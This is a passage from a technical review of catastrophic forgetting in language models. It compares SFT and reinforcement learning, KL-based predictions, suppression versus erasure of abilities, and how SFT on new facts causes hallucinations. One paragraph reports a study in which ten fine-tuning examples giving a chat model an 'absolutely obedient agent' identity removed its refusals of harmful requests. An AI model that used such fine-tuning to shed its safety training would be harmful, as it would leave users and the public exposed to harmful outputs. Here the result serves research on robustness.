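Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently ran a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen assistants of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). They measured forgetting as the average drop in score on the other two tasks as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests.

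SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama on MMLU by SFT, with responses from a 70-billion-weight Llama, raised its MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered its other scores by 38.5. GRPO raised MMLU by 14.6 points and the other scores by 0.2. On Countdown, SFT gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 on the other tests, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing. SFT gained more on IFEval, 25.2 points against 18.4, but it lost 27.8 points on the other tests, while GRPO lost 3.4. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval, and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused about as little forgetting. These results agree with *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning forgets less mainly because it uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model in training.

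KL itself predicted forgetting less well. The table shows, for the two smallest models, the drop on other tasks in points and the forward KL on the new task. "Self-SFT" means SFT on correct answers that the reference model wrote.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT drop | KL | SFT drop | KL | GRPO drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
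| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, but between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the larger KL forgot less in four rows out of six. The correlation between KL and forgetting across all 18 runs is 0.52. It is 0.54 when the runs are ranked, so the very large Countdown figures don't explain the modest correlation. Some of the reversals could be noise, since Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples. Pooling tasks may also lower the correlation, because the KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length. Still, a developer who judged forgetting by KL alone could be badly misled, since one model with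 a KL of 35 lost 0.9 points and another with a KL of 3 lost 14.

Self-SFT is also hard for the theory to explain. It trains on the reference model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, which is the closest solution in the formula above. It should therefore behave like the oracle labels and cause very little forgetting, yet the Llama model lost 34.6 points in the MMLU row. The most likely explanation is overfitting. The model trained twice on at most five samples per prompt, so it may have learned those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from. The high KL is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found that drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting, so repeated sampling as the model changes seems to keep it close to the original, and a good set of examples at the start isn't enough.

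Other replications are mixed. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when a model learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning and heavy forgetting when it learned them by SFT. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests KL directly, using several variants of fine-tuning that teach assistants new facts from documents. With synthetic news passages, larger KL went with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following (correlations of 0.22 to 0.54). With biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation rests on six points, so these results can't refute the claim, but they give it little support. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) prematurely assumes a "KL-forgetting law" in a proof.

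*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the on-policy explanation. Its experiments trained small student models to match the next-token probabilities of larger teachers. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text and held everything else constant, which a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning never does. At a low learning rate (the size of each update), average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the text. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep of learning rates, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting than student-written text at the same rate in nearly every comparison. The students also learned the new task nearly as well at the low rate, provided that they minimised the forward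 KL from the teacher.

This result and *RL's Razor* can both be right. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers and moves towards the better ones, whereas a student that writes its own text still moves towards the teacher. Sampling may therefore protect old abilities only when the target moves with the model. The finding is still a reason for caution about the other comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, but their SFT runs on language models never went below the low rate in this study. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT forgot less at a lower rate, but it then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task.

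### KL on the new task or on the old ones?

Chen and colleagues' own simulation suggests that reinforcement learning will sometimes forget. They represent old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves and train a model to cover both. When the model is a single bell curve, reinforcement learning loses slightly more of the old curve than SFT does, as one might expect because reverse KL is mode-seeking. When the model has two curves, reverse KL moves one to the new task and leaves the other nearly untouched, while forward KL takes probability from the old curve. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result, that the pressure on old knowledge shrinks exponentially as the two curves move apart. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning also forgets if the model's second curve starts far from the new task.

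In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such forgetting in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They suspected that earlier studies had used tests too familiar to the models, so they trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent datasets in sequence (medical pictures, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts). The table gives average accuracy on each task just after the model learned it and at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO.

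| Model | Method | After learning (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | SFT | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.2 |
| | GRPO | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.6 |
| | GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 | 14.8 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.5 |
| | GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.9 |
| | GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.1 |
| 8 billion | SFT | 62.59 | 42.59 | 20.0 |
| | GRPO | 66.06 | 56.56 | 9.5 |
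| | GSPO | 69.36 | 55.56 | 13.8 |

The averages include the last task, which no later training could damage, so the mean loss on the other four tasks is a quarter larger. Some losses were severe. The 4-billion-weight model reached 46% on navigation under GRPO, fell to 11% after learning mathematics, and finished at 15%, below the 21% it had scored before any training. It also lost some of its older abilities, and its average on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1.

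The title fairly corrects the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but reinforcement learning still lost much less than SFT. This comparison needs some care, because the SFT models had to answer directly while the others could reason step by step first.

Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity. What matters is how far the model's answers to old prompts have moved, and they prove a limit on the damage this can do:

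loss on an old task ≤ B × √( KL(old ‖ new) / 2 ).

The KL here is measured from the model before the new training to the model after it, over whole responses to old-task prompts. B is the range of possible scores, which is 1 for accuracy. The proof first shows that accuracy can't change by more than the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of responses. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that difference to the square root of half the KL. With a KL of 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

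For the training loss there is an exact version. Suppose a model has learned an old task so well that its probabilities p match the true frequencies of the answers, and new training changes them to q. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the average loss then rises by

Σ p × log(1/q) − Σ p × log(1/p) = Σ p × log(p/q) = KL(p ‖ q).

So on old tasks, the link between KL and forgetting is nearly true by definition. That makes it a safer claim than the one in *RL's Razor* but a less useful one, since a developer who has the old prompts can test the model on them. A large KL also doesn't always mean lower accuracy, because a model can reword every answer without forgetting anything. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had a larger KL on old tasks than the model it was compared with, yet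 retained more of its abilities.

KL on the new task can predict forgetting only if changes on new prompts carry over to old ones at a fairly steady rate. This held in the toy network, where training steps that produced a larger KL also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing. The rate may differ between pairs of tasks, and the table of Llama and Qwen runs suggests that it varies a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge at all.

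Luo and colleagues also added a KL penalty on the current task to GRPO and concluded that it limits learning without reliably improving retention. Their results are slightly more favorable to the penalty than that conclusion suggests. It reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the 2-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that its final accuracy was lower than without it, and it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less. Adding a penalty also doesn't test whether measured KL predicts forgetting.

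### New skills and human preferences

Most of these experiments teach a new skill or new facts, and none trains a model on human preferences. This matters because the theory relies on a reward of 1 or 0. With such a reward, there is a set of equally good answers, and training can settle on the one nearest the reference model. A reward model gives graded scores, so some response nearly always scores a little higher than the current ones. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the optimum is whatever scores highest, however far away it is. InstructGPT's RLHF was also on-policy, and it still caused the losses described earlier.

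DPO normally learns from a fixed set of responses, so the on-policy explanation suggests it should forget roughly as much as SFT. The SimPO result is consistent with this, but it comes from chemistry questions with known answers. In the Olmo 3 comparison described earlier, which used real preference data, DPO did better than SFT.

New and old tasks are also harder to separate in alignment, because preference training uses prompts of every kind and much of the resulting KL divergence is intended. A proper test of the prediction would train copies of one model on the same preferences with different strengths of KL penalty, then compare each copy's KL divergence on preference prompts with the number of old-task questions it no longer answers correctly. None of the studies in this section ran this test.

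They provide more evidence about the reverse problem, in which an aligned model loses its alignment when it learns something else. Across the seven benchmarks in the document-training study, fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the models had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Part of this correlation arises because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the assistant's score before fine-tuning, but the losses were large. For example, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's IFEval score fell from 80.7% to 65.8% after it learned from the news passages.

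Chen and colleagues also tested conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after GRPO on the Countdown puzzles, and 0.0% after SFT on them. The SFT model may just have learned to treat every message as a puzzle, since training on arithmetic puzzles seems unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation.

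## Are the lost abilities erased or only suppressed?

A low score, such as the Llama model's 0.0% on conversation, doesn't show whether an ability is gone or just unused. New training may have destroyed the ability by overwriting the weights that stored it. The 6-million-weight model that had no room for both Spanish and English fits this explanation, but Marek and colleagues mostly used models with at most 46 million weights, and a model with billions has far more room. Alternatively, the ability may be suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but the model now treats the prompt as a different task or fails to retrieve the answer.

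### Changing the prompt but not the weights

The simplest test is to reword the prompt without changing the fine-tuned model. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in its training data. If so, a prompt that needs the same ability but looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the ability back. Translating the prompt is an easy way to make it look different, because most fine-tuning data is in English. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

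This kind of recovery is strong evidence that the ability was only suppressed. The weights are the same, so the model can't have relearned anything, and a translated question doesn't contain the answer. A failure to recover the ability is much weaker evidence that it was erased, since some other prompt might have worked.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that worked examples in the prompt can hurt a fine-tuned model's performance. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9% to 47.4% without worked examples, and from 59.0% to 24.2%, roughly chance level, with five. The model could evidently still do much of the task, because the same weights scored 47.4% without the examples.

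They also tried to correct how the model interpreted the task by changing its internal state with function vectors. A function vector summarises a task as a list of numbers. To compute one, they gave the model prompts with worked examples and added up the average outputs of the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that most affected its answers. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to the fine-tuned model's internal state raised the score by 7.3 points on average in one set of runs. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Subtraction is better evidence that the lost abilities were only suppressed, because it uses nothing from the original model.

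Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. Their results don't fully support this, because the recovery was only partial. For the additions, they also report the best result from five layers, which makes the method look more effective.

### Brief retraining

A little retraining often restores a model's old scores, but the model may just be relearning the task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) largely rule this out with an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, trained it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 others. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions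 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies from the end of the stage. Because the facts were arbitrary, learning half of the answers could hardly have taught the model the other half. Nearly all of the facts must have survived, and the retraining must have restored the model's ability to answer with them. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task.

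Their safety experiment is less conclusive. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusal is a single general behaviour, and ten examples repeated ten times might teach it to a model that never had safety training. Training such a model on the same ten examples would settle the question. The initial drop is more informative than the recovery. Ten examples about identity can't have taught the model much about how to answer harmful requests, so its original safety training had probably suppressed that ability without erasing it.

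In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) present evidence that abilities can really be lost. They trained Llama 2 base models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, for up to ten passes. They saved copies during training, briefly trained each copy on web text resembling the pretraining data, and then tested it on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC. Copies of the 7-billion-weight model from about the first four passes scored at least as well as the base model. Later copies scored worse, even though they again predicted web text as well as the base model did. For the 13-billion-weight model, scores fell below the base model's after only two passes.

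Zhang and colleagues label the early losses "pseudo forgetting" and the later ones "actual forgetting", but the evidence doesn't fully support either label. Web text contains facts, so the early recovery may include some relearning, although the researchers limited this by choosing text that the model already predicted well. The failure to recover the later losses shows only that this amount of retraining wasn't enough. Still, it is a reason to doubt that all forgetting is spurious, though the remaining gap was only a few points.

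### A shared shift and a slow erosion

Palit and colleagues give the most convincing account of how suppression and erasure can both occur in the same model. They also used invented people, but divided them into sets A and B and drew each set's answers to a question from a separate group of possible answers. After pretraining on both sets, they trained the model only on new people, whose answers all came from B's group. Recall of B hardly suffered at first. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

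To see why, they split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = c + v,

where c is the average change over all old facts in A about the same attribute, and v is whatever is specific to that fact. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model's scores for one person's hometown are 5 for Boston (the correct answer), 3 for Lima and 1 for Oslo, and that only Oslo belongs to the new group of answers. Boston then has a probability of 0.87. If training adds 6 to Oslo's score for every person, Boston falls to 0.12 and Oslo rises to 0.87. The model now answers "Oslo", but Boston is still 7.4 times as probable as Lima, as it was before. Subtracting the shared 6 would restore the correct answer.

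When Palit and colleagues subtracted c from the real scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Their explanation for the natural recovery is that the network rescales its internal state to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and further training reduces it.

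Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights. As the model learned new facts about invented people, its recall of facts it had previously answered correctly fell and then recovered. Recall never recovered when the new facts were about real products, perhaps because a product's type helps predict its maker and so the shared shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. So even a steady decline that looks like erasure can be mostly suppression. The evidence from pretrained models is limited to this one small model, though, and the facts that the edit did not restore may really be lost.

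### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Reinforcement learning can also bring back abilities that SFT has reduced. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on worked reasoning problems and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives the models' scores (%) on tests outside the training domain at the SFT checkpoint where those scores were highest, at the end of SFT, and after reinforcement learning.

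| Model and test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| 3 billion weights, average of six tests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| IFEval | 54.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

The recovery on TruthfulQA is unlikely to come from relearning, because mathematics problems don't teach the answers to its questions about misconceptions. Instruction following barely recovered. In a separate card-game experiment, reinforcement learning helped only if it started from an intermediate SFT checkpoint, where the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems.

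Rojas Nunez and colleagues put Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct through the same two stages, training it on science questions with SFT and then continuing with reinforcement learning. In each version of the model, they searched for a circuit, meaning here the set of attention heads that carries out a task. The circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads before training, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after reinforcement learning. The SFT circuit included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the reinforcement learning circuit included 68%.

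They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than SFT does. But reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so it can't have preserved heads that SFT had already dropped. At least 16% of the original heads must have recovered their place in the circuit. The experiment can't show what reinforcement learning would do to the original model. It also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the recovery, since that would require a comparison with a model that continued SFT for just as long.

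The recovery in overlap is weak evidence that the circuits for older abilities survived. Each circuit covers about half of all heads, so a random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also identified the circuits with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

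Models also fail to state facts that they seem to hold when nobody has just trained them on something else. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels to three assistants with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the true one if it was missing, and measured knowledge as

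K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (all such pairs).

They ranked the answers in two ways. External rankings used the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would judge a given answer to be true. The internal ranking used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal ranking gives a higher K than every external one.

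One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by probability ordered three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), while the probe ordered all eight correctly (K = 1).

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external ranking, and the gain ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on other questions of the same four kinds, so some of its advantage could come from general patterns, such as what a record label's name looks like.

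Hidden knowledge does little for users. If someone asks about the bus and the model answers "BMW", it doesn't help them that a probe could have found the right answer. Sampling 1,000 answers and returning the one the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the samples.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured something similar without access to a model's internal state. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could usually supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears. It counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that asked for the relation in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not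 directly recall about a quarter to a third. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

The gap comes partly from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. The effect of reasoning is harder to dismiss, because these are single facts that need no deduction.

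Neither study compared models before and after alignment training, so neither shows that the training hid the facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) made that comparison and found that the training after pretraining does not change where a model stores factual knowledge. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar before and after. These results are evidence against wholesale erasure, though training can still change what a location stores.

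### What the difference means for repair

If training has erased a set of facts, a developer has to find out which ones are missing and teach them again. If it has only suppressed them, retraining on some of the old questions may bring back the rest, as happened when Zheng and colleagues retrained on half of them. In their experiment, this worked better than trying to prevent the loss. Accuracy on the old questions was 11% after ordinary training, 44% when the lower layers were frozen during the last stage, and 81% when half of the old data was mixed in. Retraining afterwards brought it to 96%, but might in turn suppress the new answers.

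Calderon and colleagues make a similar distinction for factual errors, between facts a model never encoded and facts it encoded but fails to recall. A larger model or more pretraining data can supply the missing facts, while better training after pretraining, or reasoning before answering, can help the model recall the ones it has.

Some repairs work but don't show whether the lost abilities were erased or only suppressed. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, keeps only the largest directions of the difference, and adds these back to the original weights. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this reversed 81% of the damage on average and kept 97% of the performance on the new task. Averaging the two sets of weights reversed 76%. Abro and Tahir's method is almost the opposite of the one that worked for Palit and colleagues, who removed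 the largest direction and kept the others. The two studies measured different kinds of damage, so both may be right, but neither method is yet safe to use in general.

Abro and Tahir's success also doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still had the lost abilities, because their method restores part of the original weights, which did have them. That may not matter to a developer who has kept the original weights, but someone who has only the fine-tuned model can't use this method and has to hope the model still has the abilities.

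## Why does supervised fine-tuning make models get known facts wrong?

The experiments on invented people showed that a model can stop giving old facts as answers when it learns new ones. SFT creates the same situation with real facts, because the people or models that write the example responses sometimes include facts that the model being trained never learned in pretraining. Most studies define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning. This definition excludes false answers to questions the model could never answer, although users would call those hallucinations too.

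### Learning facts the model did not know

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues published in 2024. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from templates such as "Where was [a person] born?"

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. Their scheme, SliCK, uses these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

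| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is right with all ten sets of examples | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is right with some sets | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each and varied the share whose answers the model didn't already know. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact but shared no subjects or answers with the training questions. Learning the training facts therefore couldn't help with the test, and any drop in the score had to come mostly from the model making worse use of what it already knew.

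The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer the known questions. Test scores peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had fitted everything, and the more unknown facts it had learned, the lower its score. A simple equation describes the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

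accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted / all examples).

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 ≈ 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% when it has fitted all of it. Measured accuracy for this mixture peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of about 4.2 points matches the measured one.

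The 4-point drop looks mild partly because the test includes many questions the model could never answer. The damage is clearer in copies trained on a single category. The table shows accuracy (%) at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. "Natural mix" has all four categories in their usual proportions.

| Training questions | HighlyKnown test questions, best point | After 50 passes | All test questions, best point | After 50 passes |
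|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 | 95.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got wrong more than 40% of the HighlyKnown questions, which it had once answered correctly every time. No developer would train a model this way, however. With the natural mix of known and unknown facts, more than a third of them unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell by only 2.5 points, even after 50 passes through the data. Known examples evidently protect a model's existing knowledge while it learns new facts.

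Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the highest overall score, even though the model knew the HighlyKnown questions better. The score was highest because training on MaybeKnown questions raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones.

### Training with and without new facts

The original study tested a single model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions about four kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the language of a written work, and tested them on held-out HighlyKnown questions.

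The smallest model's accuracy on the held-out questions reached 93% within the first two passes, as it learned the format. It then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A copy trained only on the known questions stayed at about 96%. In the two larger models, accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower after learning the new facts than after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model held less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model's accuracy fell 21 points, from 64% to 43%.

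The comparison is good evidence that new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause most of the damage. But training on known facts can also do harm. Kaplan and colleagues found that the accuracy of the copy trained only on known questions fell from about 16% to 5% on WeaklyKnown questions, while the copy that also learned new facts stayed near 14%. They suggest that practice on easy questions makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts it knows only weakly.

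In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a Qwen2 and a Llama 3 model only on MaybeKnown questions. Afterwards, 21% of the questions that had been HighlyKnown for the Qwen2 model no longer were, including 9% that had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. For the Llama 3 model, the figures were 14% and 1%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question leaves the HighlyKnown category after a single wrong top answer in ten. The drops to the lowest two categories are harder to attribute to chance, at least for the Qwen2 model.

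### Learning the task without the facts

A developer often wants a model to learn a format or style from examples and doesn't care whether it also learns the facts in them. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of learning by freezing some of the weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, made up of the attention heads described earlier, and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and earlier research links it to storing facts. The table shows the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy (%) at the end of training.

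| Weights that training could change | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention weights were trained, the model learned how to answer the questions but learned almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. Freezing the other weights seems to work because it stops the model from learning the facts, so the choice of attention probably matters less than it appears to. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward part, the model that learned 9% of the new facts kept 92% of the held-out ones, and the model that learned 24% kept 88%. In the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training the whole attention part did not prevent forgetting, and the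 researchers had to train only one component of it. A developer would need to check how many new facts a model has learned before relying on this method.

### Self-distillation

Freezing is no use to someone who wants the model to learn the new facts. For this case Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on known questions, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained on the full mixture with

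loss = L + λ × τ² × KL( copy ‖ model ).

L is the ordinary next-token loss. The KL term is the KL divergence averaged over every token of the training text. On-policy self-distillation instead uses text that the model writes. The temperature τ divides both models' scores before they become probabilities, so a τ below 1 gives the most probable tokens more weight. The experiments used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

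It may seem odd that this works, since the penalty resists the change that the first term asks for. A small example helps. Suppose the new fact is that an invented town, Bergadena, is in Greece, and the frozen copy gives France a probability of 0.6, Italy 0.3 and Greece 0.1. For a single answer with λ = 1 and τ = 1, the loss is lowest at the average of the copy's distribution and one that gives Greece a probability of 1:

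- Greece: (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55
- France: (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.30
- Italy: (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15

The model now answers "Greece", but France is still twice as probable as Italy. Plain SFT would keep pushing the probability of Greece towards 1 and the others towards 0. (At τ = 0.5, the compromise for Greece is about 0.6.) Self-distillation therefore lets the model learn a fact without pushing it towards certainty.

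With self-distillation, the 1.5-billion-weight model ended at 90.8% on the held-out questions, about 2 points below its peak, and still learned 93.4% of the new facts. The larger models ended at about 95%. Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that limit the change in the weights. These did much worse, with held-out accuracy between 80% and 83% at each method's best setting.

They also varied which part of the output distribution the penalty covers. Applying it to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens protected the old facts nearly as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but 76 random tokens gave no protection. This fits the example above, since the most likely tokens are the rival answers.

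### A test with ordinary instructions

Developers don't usually train on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of instructions and responses that Zhang and colleagues used. They turned facts from Alpaca's examples into questions and tested the model on 229 that it had known well before fine-tuning. To assess the quality of its responses, they had a larger Llama model compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

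| Training | Responses preferred by the judge (%) | Known facts at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Both methods kept more known facts than SFT, and self-distillation did so without making the responses worse. (The judge's preferences varied by a point or two between identical runs, so the small lead over SFT means little.)

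SFT did much less damage here than with lists of facts. The study reports a 7.4-point drop from the SFT model's peak of 86.9%, reached after three passes. The final model scored 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of six questions out of 229. Stopping after three passes would have left the model more accurate on these questions than the base model. The result supports self-distillation, but it is weak evidence that ordinary instruction tuning does much harm to factual knowledge.

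### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. The habit explanation is that SFT rewards the model for answering every question, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The capacity explanation is that new facts compete with old ones for the model's limited capacity. The interference explanation is that the model represents similar things in similar ways, so an update about one changes its answers about the others.

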